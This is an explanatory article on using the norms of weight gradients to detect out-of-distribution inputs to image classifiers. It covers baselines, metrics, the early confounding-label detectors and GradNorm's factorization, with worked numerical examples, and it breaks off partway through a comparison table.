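# Parameter-gradient norm scores for out-of-distribution detection

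## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and what a weight gradient measures

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of telling whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from another source and usually belong to a class the model doesn't know. Parameter-gradient norm scores are one family of methods for this task. The detector computes a loss on a single input and the gradient of that loss with respect to a trained classifier's weights, which measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in them. It then uses the size of the gradient, its norm, as a sign of how familiar the input is. These methods are post-hoc, meaning they need no retraining. Researchers have worked on the idea since 2018, mostly with image classifiers.

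### Why a classifier always picks a known class

An image classifier passes the image through a stack of layers. What reaches the last layer is a list of activations, the feature vector h. The last layer multiplies h by a weight matrix W and adds a bias, which gives one raw score, or logit, f_c for each of the C classes. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(f_c) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_C))

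These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows, and none is reserved for images outside the known classes. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a digit classifier that receives a picture of a cat. The network has to divide all of its probability among the ten digits, so some digit gets the highest score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the closed-set assumption behind this design, which is that test data will come from the same distribution as the training data, although in practice a network can receive any kind of input.

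The ten probabilities for the cat often aren't close to equal, because the exponential in the softmax magnifies small differences between logits. With three classes and logits of 2, 0 and 0, the top class gets 79%. If the 2 becomes a 4, it gets 96%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its top class a probability of 91% on average.

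The usual benchmarks define OOD by an input's class, so a strange appearance alone does not make an input OOD. A blurry photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *OpenOOD v1.5*. If a classifier covers only animals, a photograph of a car is OOD even when it is sharp.

### Scores, thresholds and the usual baselines

A detector assigns each input x a score S(x) and compares it with a threshold γ. If S(x) is at least γ, the system accepts the input and uses the classifier's answer. Otherwise, it rejects the input and might pass it to a person. Practitioners usually set γ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. This requires no OOD examples, which helps because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be. Here, a higher score means a more familiar input, so a quantity that is higher for unfamiliar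 inputs must be negated first.

Papers on gradient scores often compare against three baselines. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the oldest, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the largest of the p_c. Only the ordering of the scores matters, and real digits tend to score even higher than the 91% figure for pure noise. In that same experiment, MSP ranked a digit above a noise image about 90% of the time.

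The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), is computed from the logits before the softmax. With its sign flipped so that higher means more familiar, it is log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_C)). Adding 5 to every logit raises this score by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the score keeps information about the overall level of the logits that the softmax discards. Liu and colleagues give the example of a familiar and an unfamiliar image whose top probabilities were nearly the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, while their scores were 11.19 and 7.11. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on images of plant disease, includes the energy score as a baseline and also notes that the softmax discards the magnitude of the logits.

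The third baseline uses the feature vector h. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) computes the mean feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, both from the training set. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance from h to the nearest class mean. This distance gives less weight to directions in which the features vary a lot. The score needs a pass over the training data, whereas MSP and energy need only the network's output.

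### The usual test data

For testing, researchers take one labelled dataset as ID and borrow OOD images from others. The ID set is usually CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, each with 50,000 small training images in 10 or 100 classes, or ImageNet-1k, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Against ImageNet, Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, the paper that introduced the GradNorm score, used four OOD sets:

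- iNaturalist: 10,000 photographs of plants and animals.
- SUN and Places: 10,000 pictures of scenes from each.
- Textures: 5,640 images of surfaces and patterns.

Against CIFAR a common choice is SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, together with textures and scenes.

OOD test images taken from another dataset can belong to classes the network was trained on. SUN and ImageNet share some categories, so Huang and colleagues sampled only from SUN classes that are not in ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 scene images from their CIFAR tests for a similar reason. They also sort their OOD sets into near-OOD, which is harder to tell from the training classes, and far-OOD, which is easier. For a CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and SVHN is far-OOD.

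### AUROC and FPR95

Two metrics summarise how well a score separates ID from OOD inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. It ranges from 50% for guessing to 100% for perfect separation. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

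Suppose a test has 20 ID images and 10 OOD images, with these scores:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID images | eighteen at 8, one at 5, one at 2 |
| OOD images | three at 6, one at 3, six at 1 |

A threshold of 5 accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, or 95%. It also accepts three of the 10 OOD images, those at 6, so FPR95 is 30%. AUROC is the fraction of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. There are 20 × 10 = 200 pairs. The eighteen ID images at 8 score higher in all 180 of their pairs, the one at 5 in seven, and the one at 2 in six. That makes 193 of 200, an AUROC of 96.5%. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still accept almost a third of the OOD images, because FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images, while AUROC averages over all of them.

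Negating every score lowers AUROC to 3.5% and raises FPR95 to 100%. An AUROC below 50% means that the score ranks inputs in reverse, with OOD inputs tending to look more familiar than ID ones. A score that carries no information would have an AUROC of 50%. Flipping the sign would fix a reversed ranking if one knew beforehand that the sign was wrong, but the right sign can depend on the OOD data. On one ImageNet network, Huang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 46.33% for the Mahalanobis score against iNaturalist and 72.10% against Textures. Flipping the sign would raise the first to 53.67% but lower the second to 27.90%.

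FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ in which class they count as positive. Huang and colleagues count ID inputs as positive, as in the definition above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their figure is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the 30-image example, catching at least 95% of the ten OOD images means catching all ten, and the detector then wrongly rejects two of the 20 ID images. The same scores therefore give an FPR95 of 10% instead of 30%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

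### What the gradient with respect to the weights measures

A loss measures how far the network's output is from some target. Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true class y. The loss is zero when p_y is 1 and grows as p_y shrinks. The target can also be a vector of probabilities t, and the cross-entropy is then −(t_1 log p_1 + … + t_C log p_C). The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from t to p is this cross-entropy minus the entropy of t. That entropy doesn't depend on the weights, so the two losses have identical gradients, and papers use them interchangeably.

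If an output p assigns probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes, the cross-entropy is 0.36 with the first class as target and 2.30 with the third. With the uniform target u, which gives each class 1/3, it is 1.42. Subtracting the entropy of u, which is log 3 or about 1.10, leaves a KL divergence KL(u‖p) of 0.32.

The parameter gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, one number per weight. If a weight's derivative is 3, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in a single sweep from the output back towards the input, applying the chain rule one layer at a time. The sweep starts at the logits, where the derivative of the cross-entropy is simply p_c − t_c, the gap between output and target. The weight that connects feature i to class c then has the derivative

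h_i × (p_c − t_c)

and the sweep carries on into the earlier layers. During training, an optimiser uses these numbers to adjust the weights. A detector leaves the weights alone and looks only at how large the numbers are. Roughly, the gradient shows how much leverage small changes to the weights would have on the loss for this one input.

A norm reduces the list to one score. The L_p norm of a vector g is (|g_1|^p + |g_2|^p + …)^(1/p), where the exponent p is unrelated to the softmax output. For a vector with entries 3 and −4, the L1 norm is 3 + 4 = 7 and the L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length, is 5. As the exponent grows, the norm approaches 4, the largest absolute value among the entries.

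The same backward pass can continue past the first layer to the image, where it gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each input pixel instead of each weight. ODIN, the detector that Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, uses this input gradient. It runs the image through the network, then nudges every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that would raise the probability of the predicted class. It runs the altered image through the network again, divides the logits by a large constant called the temperature, and takes the maximum softmax probability as the score. The nudge tends to raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. On one CIFAR-10 network, with crops from the Tiny ImageNet dataset as OOD, the nudge and the temperature together cut FPR95 from 34.7%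 to 4.3%.

ODIN uses the gradient only to alter the image, and its score is still a softmax probability. A parameter-gradient method leaves the image unchanged and uses the size of the weight gradient as the score. Surveys and tables often label both methods "gradient-based", but results for one are little evidence of how well the other works.

### The missing label

Every formula for the weight gradient contains a target t. In training, the target is the true class. At test time the true class is unknown, and for an OOD input it usually isn't among the C classes. The detector therefore has to supply its own target, and researchers have tried several.

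Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, use the network's predicted class as the label. Jinsol Lee and Ghassan AlRegib point out in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020) that trying every class in turn would require a number of gradient computations proportional to the number of classes. They instead use what they call a confounding label, one that differs from every label the network saw in training. Huang and colleagues use the uniform target u, and Igoe and colleagues average the gradient norm over possible labels, weighting each label by the probability the network gives it.

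The choice looks like a technicality, but it can reverse the meaning of the score. Imagine two images with equally large feature vectors, one on which the network is confident, with p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and one on which it is not, with p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The L1 norm of the gap p − t comes out as follows:

| Target t | Confident output | Unsure output |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 0.04 | 1.20 |
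| Uniform | 1.29 | 0.13 |

The unsure image has the larger gradient when the target is the predicted class, and the confident image has the larger gradient when the target is uniform. If the network is confident on familiar inputs and unsure on unfamiliar ones, a large gradient suggests an unfamiliar input in the first case and a familiar one in the second. The first score therefore needs a minus sign to fit the convention that higher means more familiar. However, the assumption about confidence may fail, as the 91% on random noise suggests. The example also uses equal feature vectors h, but these differ between real images and can change the size of the gradient, because h multiplies every entry of the last-layer gradient.

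Besides the target, the designer of such a score chooses which layers to include and which norm to use. The last layer's gradient needs only h and the gap p − t, both available after the forward pass. Including earlier layers requires a full backward pass for each image. The L1 norm sums the absolute values of the entries, while the L2 norm squares them first, so a few large entries can dominate.

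## 2018 to 2020: large weight gradients as a sign of an unfamiliar input

Between 2018 and 2020, the first researchers to score inputs by their weight gradients took a large gradient as a sign that the input was unfamiliar. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk mainly tested the size of the gradient directly as a score. Lee and AlRegib trained a second network on gradient sizes. Their figures were much higher but are harder to interpret.

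### The predicted class as the label

With the predicted class ŷ as the label, the loss is −log p_ŷ. Oberdiek and colleagues summarize its gradient, either for each layer or for the whole network, by its L1 and L2 norms, minimum, maximum and some other statistics.

A training step on this loss would make the network more confident in the answer it has just given. If the gradient is large, the network would have to relearn a lot to treat that answer as true. Oberdiek and colleagues call this "re-learning-stress" and interpret it as uncertainty.

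Much of this stress is ordinary softmax uncertainty. The L1 norm of the gap between output and label is 2(1 − p_ŷ), where p_ŷ is the maximum softmax probability. Backpropagation multiplies this gap by the activations and weights of the layers it passes through, which can add information. But as p_ŷ approaches 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero in every layer, even if the answer is wrong. The score therefore misses unfamiliar images that the network classifies with very high confidence.

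The experiments used small networks, with three convolutional layers and a softmax layer, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits from a dataset called EMNIST. The OOD inputs were 20,000 EMNIST letters, CIFAR-10 images shrunk and converted to greyscale, and 20,000 images of uniform random noise. Oberdiek and colleagues trained ten networks on different random splits of the digits and averaged the results. They compared the gradient metrics with the maximum softmax probability and with the entropy of the softmax output, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. These are the AUROCs, in percent, for telling correctly classified digits from each OOD set:

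| OOD set | Maximum softmax | Entropy | L2 gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 87.62 | 88.44 | 87.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.13 | 99.42 | 98.34 |
| Uniform noise | 92.95 | 93.52 | 91.05 |

The gradient norm did well on all three sets but never beat either of the two scores that take less compute, so these results show no benefit from running a backward pass to get a single norm. All three scores reached about 97.8% at separating correctly classified digits from misclassified ones.

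The predicted-class label did much worse on a larger problem, when Huang and colleagues later tried it on an ImageNet network using the L1 norm of the last layer's gradient. ID images tended to have smaller gradients, as in the earlier work, but the ID and OOD distributions overlapped heavily. With the SUN scenes as OOD, FPR95 was about 95%, which is what random guessing would give and 48 percentage points higher than with the uniform target.

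Other work from these years found large gradients on inputs that a network gets wrong. *Gradient Similarity* (2018) examined adversarial inputs, images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The altered images had larger gradient norms than the originals for every attack tested except BIM-B, possibly because BIM-B's images left the network confident in its wrong answer. *GraN* (2020) introduced a detector that uses the gradient norm of each layer to identify misclassified and adversarial inputs, on the premise that misclassified examples have larger gradients.

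### What a meta-classifier added

Oberdiek and colleagues also fed the entropy and the gradient metrics of every layer into a meta-classifier, a second, much smaller model that predicts whether the network's answer is correct. At first they trained it only on digits, some of which the network had misclassified, so its training data included no OOD examples.

The best version was a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty, which discourages large coefficients. It did slightly better than entropy alone on letters (89.34%) and noise (93.86%), and slightly worse on CIFAR-10 (99.23%). Without the penalty, its CIFAR-10 score fell to 80.26%. A small neural network in the same role also generalized badly, scoring 80.55% on a pool of five OOD sets, compared with 96.04% for entropy alone.

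Adding a few OOD examples to the neural network's training data helped far more than adding gradient metrics to entropy had. Adding 200 images of uniform noise, labelled as wrong answers, raised its score on the pool from 80.55% to 95.49%. Also adding 200 CIFAR-10 images and 200 characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, raised it to 96.64%. That is 0.60 points above entropy and 0.81 points above the maximum softmax probability, the latter being the gain that Oberdiek and colleagues report.

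However, the meta-classifier had now trained on the same kinds of data as three of the five sets in the pool. The other two gave mixed results. On Gaussian noise it scored 98.17% against 94.36% for entropy, perhaps because it had trained on another kind of noise. On notMNIST, a set of letters in computer fonts, it scored 94.86% against 95.41% for entropy. Entropy was also one of its inputs, so the gains can't be attributed to the gradients alone.

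### Confounding labels

Lee and AlRegib's *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* uses a confounding label instead of the predicted class. An ordinary label has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class, while a confounding label has either no 1s or more than one. Their detection experiments use the label with a 1 for every class.

The all-ones label needs a loss other than softmax cross-entropy, because softmax probabilities can't all be 1. Lee and AlRegib use binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. In its usual form, a sigmoid function turns each logit into its own probability, σ(f_c) = 1/(1 + exp(−f_c)). For the all-ones label, the loss is the average of −log σ(f_c) over the C classes. Its derivative with respect to logit f_c is (σ(f_c) − 1)/C, which is always negative, so raising any logit lowers the loss.

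Igoe and colleagues describe this loss as cross-entropy with the uniform target, but the two behave differently. Raising all the logits by the same amount, which the softmax ignores, changes the derivative of the all-ones loss at the logits but not that of the uniform-target loss. Here are three possible outputs of a three-class network:

| Logits | Top softmax probability | L1 norm of the all-ones derivative at the logits |
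|---|---|---|
| 4, −2, −2 | 0.995 | 0.59 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0.995 | 0.33 |
| 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The first two outputs are equally confident, but one has a larger derivative than the unsure output in the last row and the other has a smaller one. Whether a confident, familiar image has the larger or smaller gradient therefore depends not only on the loss but also on the overall level of the logits and the earlier layers.

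For each image, Lee and AlRegib compute the squared L2 norm of the gradient for each parameter set, meaning the weights or the biases of one layer. To show that these norms are informative, they trained ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on MNIST, another set of handwritten digits. The gradients were small on MNIST test images and much larger on images from CIFAR-10, SVHN, TinyImageNet and LSUN, a set of scenes. The separation was clearer in some layers than in others. The loss values overlapped across the datasets, so the gradients carried information that the loss did not.

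### The trained detector and its results

In the final step of Lee and AlRegib's method, a small neural network with two fully connected layers takes the list of squared norms and classifies the image as familiar or unfamiliar. They trained a separate detector for each pair of ID and OOD datasets. They collected gradients on test images from both datasets, then used 40% for training, 40% for validation and 20% for testing. The table below shows the AUROCs in percent. The Mahalanobis column gives results for the full version of that method, which also alters the input and combines features from several layers.

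| ID set | OOD set | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis | Gradient detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 88.30 | 97.10 | 99.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.06 | 99.68 | 93.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 92.79 | 99.86 | 99.86 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 81.50 | 95.05 | 99.79 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 83.69 | 99.23 | 99.77 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 82.85 | 99.54 | 99.93 |

The one weak result is CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, where both datasets contain everyday objects and animals.

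Lee and AlRegib also tested whether the detector could tell clean images from corrupted ones. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, haze and other corruptions, its AUROC was at least 99.75% in every case, even at the mildest of five severity levels. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC ranged from about 90% to 99.9%. The traffic-sign dataset CURE-TSR was harder. The detector scored 50.20%, about chance, with the mildest noise and 94.81% with the strongest. It beat the Mahalanobis score in most of these tests, but not under heavy snow, where it scored 97.66% and the Mahalanobis score reached 99.98%. Under the class-based definition of OOD, a corrupted picture of a stop sign is still ID, so these tests measure sensitivity to image quality more than the ability to detect unknown classes.

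### Do unfamiliar inputs need new features?

*Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* explains the results in terms of what the network would have to learn. Suppose a classifier of dogs and horses is given a new label, "car". If the image is familiar, the network already has features that represent it and only needs to connect them to the new label. If the image is unfamiliar, the network must also learn new features, so the total change is larger, and Lee and AlRegib expect a larger gradient.

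The last step is weak because a gradient measures how steeply the loss changes at the current weights, which can be very different from how far the weights would have to move. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w, now at 0. If the loss on one image is 50(w − 0.1)², the gradient has size 10 and the weight needs to move by 0.1. If the loss on another image is 0.5(w − 5)², the gradient is half as large, at 5, but the weight needs to move fifty times as far, by 5.

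It is also doubtful that fitting the all-ones label requires new features. The network can fit the label on any single image, familiar or not, just by raising the biases of its last layer. Igoe and colleagues, who named the argument the feature-extraction hypothesis, make a similar point about the uniform target. They later ran an experiment that went against the hypothesis.

The MNIST demonstration fits the argument, and so does a larger version of it. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The more complex the training data, the smaller the gap between gradients on ID and OOD images, as one would expect if varied data teach a network more widely useful features. But the networks also differed in test accuracy, which was 98.24% for the MNIST network and only 32.06% for the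 ImageNet network. That low accuracy alone might explain the ImageNet network's small gap.

The argument also seems to imply that detection should be easier with SVHN as the ID set than with CIFAR-10. A network trained on house numbers should lack the features for animals and vehicles, whereas a CIFAR-10 network, with its more varied training, should cope better with digits. The two directions scored almost equally, at 99.79% with SVHN as ID and 99.84% with CIFAR-10 as ID. This is weak evidence against the argument, because scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show.

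The AUROCs of a trained detector can't establish that unfamiliar images have larger gradients, because the detector learns the direction of the difference from its training examples. It would do just as well if unfamiliar images had smaller gradients, or larger ones in some layers and smaller ones in others. Only the plots of the gradients are evidence of the direction.

Large gradients do not indicate an unfamiliar input under every loss. GradNorm, which uses the uniform target, relies on familiar images having the larger gradients. The older assumption that unfamiliar inputs have larger gradients has lasted longer in methods that use predicted labels. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses gradients to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data that differ from its training set, and contrasts its larger gradients on such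 data with GradNorm's assumption. According to the summary in *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025), this method, called GDScore, gives each input a pseudo-label and takes the norm of the last layer's cross-entropy gradient. The inputs in that setting still belong to known classes, so the result doesn't show that inputs from unknown classes also have larger gradients. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes the same intuition applied to single pixels of street scenes.

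### A detector trained on the sets it was tested on

Huang and colleagues object that Lee and AlRegib trained their detector on the OOD datasets themselves. The 20% of images in the final test were new to the detector, but they came from the same sources as the 40% used to train it. A detector trained on thousands of SVHN images labelled "unfamiliar" only has to recognize SVHN. The maximum softmax probability uses no such examples, so the comparison between 88.30% and 99.84% isn't fair.

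To compare the method with GradNorm, Huang and colleagues retrained the detector with uniform noise standing in for the OOD data. They used an ImageNet network and their four usual OOD sets. These are the FPR95 figures, in percent:

| OOD set | Gradient detector trained on noise | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 75.49 | 50.03 |
| SUN | 73.82 | 46.48 |
| Places | 87.90 | 60.86 |
| Textures | 43.39 | 61.42 |
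| Average | 70.15 | 54.70 |

The detector's average AUROC was 78.27%, compared with 86.31% for GradNorm. But the detector scored clearly higher than GradNorm on Textures, possibly because surfaces and patterns look more like noise than scenes or animals do.

The retest supports the objection, but it doesn't show how much of the original result came from seeing the test sets, because it changed the ID data, the network and the OOD sets along with the detector's training examples. A retest on CIFAR-10 and SVHN would have isolated the effect. Noise may also be an unusually poor substitute for OOD data, since a detector can learn to separate photographs from noise without learning anything that helps it separate one kind of photograph from another. The 70.15% is best read as the method's performance with one easily generated substitute.

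### The later papers

Lee and AlRegib (2021) came closest to answering the objection, before it had been published at a conference. In *Open-Set Recognition with Gradient-Based Representations*, they trained the detector without any images from the unknown classes. Of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they treated six as known and four as unknown. They trained a classifier on four of the known classes and used the other two as stand-ins for unknown classes when training the detector. On the four actual unknown classes, the detector's AUROC was 83.8%, compared with 67.7% for the maximum softmax probability and 90.3% for the best rival, which models the known classes with Gaussian distributions.

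So the gradients remain useful when the detector has never seen the unknown classes, though the results are far below 99.84%. Part of the drop must come from the harder task, since the known and unknown classes here belong to the same dataset. Lee and AlRegib attribute the detector's weaker result to its having only two pretend-unknown classes to learn from.

In a second experiment, all ten CIFAR-10 classes were known and the unknown images came from ImageNet and LSUN. The detector was again trained only on CIFAR-10, this time with six classes as known and four as pretend unknowns. With "unknown" counted as an eleventh class, the system's accuracy was between 84.2% and 92.2% on four test sets, higher than the best rival's on each. This is better evidence for the method than the 2020 table, because the detector was not trained on any images from ImageNet or LSUN.

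The two papers that followed returned to the original design. Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added a second network architecture and tests on adversarial images. They also recast the explanation in terms of "effective expressivity", the representational power a network gains from its training data. They kept the 40-40-20 split. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet rose to 96.92%, and against SVHN it stayed at 99.84%.

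The 2023 paper renamed the idea again, this time to "purview", the extra capacity a network would need to represent an input that differs from its training data. Lee and colleagues now averaged over five-fold cross-validation with two random seeds, which makes the figures more stable, but they still trained the OOD detector on images from the set it was tested on. They also added harder OOD sets. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the detector's AUROC on a ResNet was 85.78%. The maximum softmax probability, which involved no training on CIFAR-100 images, reached 87.71%.

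The new tests included "fixed" versions of the resized ImageNet and LSUN images from the earlier papers. On the same ResNet, the AUROC fell from 96.88% to 89.02% for ImageNet and from 99.90% to 92.23% for LSUN. The fixed versions draw on the same image collections, so some of the earlier success probably came from how the images had been resized.

A comparison in the same paper weakens the case for confounding labels. When Lee and colleagues replaced the all-ones label with the predicted class, which is an ordinary label, AUROC fell from 99.90% to 99.84% against SVHN and from 96.88% to 95.09% against ImageNet. The all-ones label helps a little, but a trained detector gets most of its accuracy without it.

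Only the adversarial-attack experiments tested the detector on kinds of input it had not trained on. After training on images from one attack, BIM, the detector scored between 90% and 98% on five other attacks against a ResNet. On a sixth, the "semantic" attack, it scored 60.50%, compared with 90.15% after training on that attack. The paper does not run an equivalent test on OOD datasets, such as training on SVHN and testing on LSUN, so it does not answer Huang and colleagues' objection.

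## 2021: GradNorm, its formula and its cost

GradNorm, which Huang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2021, computes the gradient of the loss with the uniform target u, for the last layer's weights only, and uses the gradient's L1 norm as the score. A large norm suggests that the image is familiar. The method needs no trained detector or OOD examples. Its formula is short enough to work through by hand, and the final form needs no backward pass.

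### The derivative at the logits

The loss is the KL divergence from u to the softmax output p:

KL(u‖p) = −(1/C) × (log p_1 + … + log p_C) − log C

Each −log p_c is the cross-entropy if c were the true class. The loss is therefore the cross-entropy averaged over all C labels, minus a constant, and its gradient is the average of the gradients for the individual labels. Weighting every label equally lets Huang and colleagues compute a gradient without knowing the true label.

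The softmax gives log p_c = f_c − log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_C)). Substituting this into the loss gives

KL(u‖p) = log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_C)) − (f_1 + … + f_C)/C − log C

The first term is the energy score and the second is the mean logit. Raising logit f_k slightly increases the first term at the rate p_k and the second at the rate 1/C, so

∂KL/∂f_k = p_k − 1/C

With four classes, a class with probability 0.85 has a derivative of 0.6, and a class with probability 0.05 has a derivative of −0.2. A training step on this loss would lower the first logit and raise the second, which flattens the output. If the output is uniform, the derivatives are zero in every layer. The gradient measures how strongly the loss pushes the output towards a uniform distribution. Huang and colleagues expect larger gradients for familiar images, because training concentrates the probability on one class for such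 images.

Swapping the arguments of KL(u‖p) in code gives a score that can rank the most confident images as unfamiliar. The reverse divergence, KL(p‖u), is also zero for a uniform output and largest when one class has all the probability. But its derivative at logit k is p_k × (log p_k + H), where H is the entropy of p, and this shrinks to zero as the output approaches certainty. For the unsure output (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the L1 norm of these derivatives is 0.34, and for the confident output (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) it is only 0.27. With KL(u‖p), the norms are 0.40 and 1.44.

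### The feature term and the output term

For the weight W_ik, which connects feature i to class k, the derivative is then

∂KL/∂W_ik = h_i × (p_k − 1/C)

These derivatives form a matrix with one row for each of the m features and one column per class. It is the outer product of h and p − u, meaning that every entry is one number from the first vector times one number from the second. Adding up the absolute values gives a sum over all pairs, which separates into two sums:

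GradNorm = (|h_1| + … + |h_m|) × (|p_1 − 1/C| + … + |p_C − 1/C|) = U × V

This identity is exact. Huang and colleagues define V with the terms |1 − C × p_k| and divide the product by C, which gives the same score. In a residual network the features are normally non-negative, so the feature term U is their sum.

The same factorization works for any L_q norm. Each gradient entry contributes |h_i|^q × |p_k − 1/C|^q, so the sum over all pairs is a sum over i times a sum over k. The L_q norm of the gradient is therefore the L_q norm of h times the L_q norm of p − u. As q goes to infinity, this becomes the largest |h_i| times the largest |p_k − 1/C|.

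The order of averaging and taking the norm is essential. GradNorm averages the gradients over the labels first, so gradients that point in different directions can cancel. If a detector instead took the L1 norm of each label's gradient and then averaged the norms, the norm for label c would be 2(1 − p_c) × U. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the average would be 2(1 − 1/C) × U for any output, so the score would depend only on the feature term U and not on the network's confidence.

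The two terms have very different ranges. U has no upper limit. V runs from 0 for a uniform output to 2(1 − 1/C) for a certain one, which is 1.5 with four classes and 1.998 with 1,000. With many classes, V also stays close to its maximum for a wide range of outputs, as these cases for 1,000 classes show:

| Output | Maximum softmax | V (L1) | L2 version of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probability on one class | 1.00 | 1.998 | 1.00 |
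| Even split over 10 classes | 0.10 | 1.980 | 0.31 |
| Even split over 100 classes | 0.01 | 1.800 | 0.09 |

V is nearly the same whether an ImageNet network splits its probability evenly among ten classes or puts almost all of it on one. Among images whose outputs concentrate on a few dozen classes or fewer, the L1 score's ranking therefore depends almost entirely on U. The L2 norm is much more sensitive to how the probability is divided among the top classes.

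A temperature T, which divides the logits before the softmax, changes how much each term affects the ranking. A very low temperature pushes every output towards certainty, so V is almost the same for all images and the score ranks them by U alone. At a very high temperature, p_k − 1/C becomes proportional to the difference between f_k and the mean logit, so the ranking changes because V now measures how spread out the logits are. Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker results at high temperatures to V approaching zero, but that can't be the whole reason, because multiplying every score by the same small number leaves the ranking unchanged. They use T = 1 unless stated otherwise.

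### A worked example

Take a network with three features and four classes, so that 1/C is 0.25. A familiar image has h = (2, 0, 1) and p = (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). The gaps p − u are 0.6, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, and the gradient matrix is:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (h = 2) | 1.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Feature 2 (h = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 3 (h = 1) | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

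The absolute values add up to 3.6. The shorter calculation, multiplying U = 3 by V = 1.2, also gives 3.6.

An unfamiliar image, A, has smaller feature values and more even output probabilities, with h = (1, 1, 0.5) and p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Here U is 2.5 and V is 0.4, so the score is 1.0. A threshold between 1.0 and 3.6 separates the two images correctly.

A second unfamiliar image, B, has the same low-confidence output but features four times as large, h = (4, 4, 2). V is still 0.4, but U is now 10 and the score is 4.0. The detector ranks B above the familiar image, so no threshold can accept the familiar image and reject B. The KL divergence depends only on p and would have ranked all three images correctly, since it is 0.90 for the familiar image and 0.12 for both unfamiliar ones. The feature term can therefore help or hurt detection, depending on whether the network produces small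 or large features for unfamiliar images.

Image B is slightly artificial, because its output can stay the same only if its features add equal amounts to all four logits, so that p depends only on the biases. Larger features usually sharpen the output too. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that the logits grow in proportion to the feature vector, which pushes the softmax towards certainty. If the biases were zero, quadrupling A's features would multiply its logits by four and change p to about (0.72, 0.23, 0.05, 0.00). V would rise from 0.4 to 0.95 and the score to about 9.5. Large features on an unfamiliar image would then affect the score through both U and V.

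### The same images under the predicted-class loss

With the predicted class as the label, the output term becomes 2(1 − p_max), where p_max is the maximum softmax probability. The last-layer gradient is still an outer product with h, so its L1 norm is 2(1 − p_max) × U.

| Image | U | V | GradNorm (large = familiar) | Predicted-class norm (large = unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
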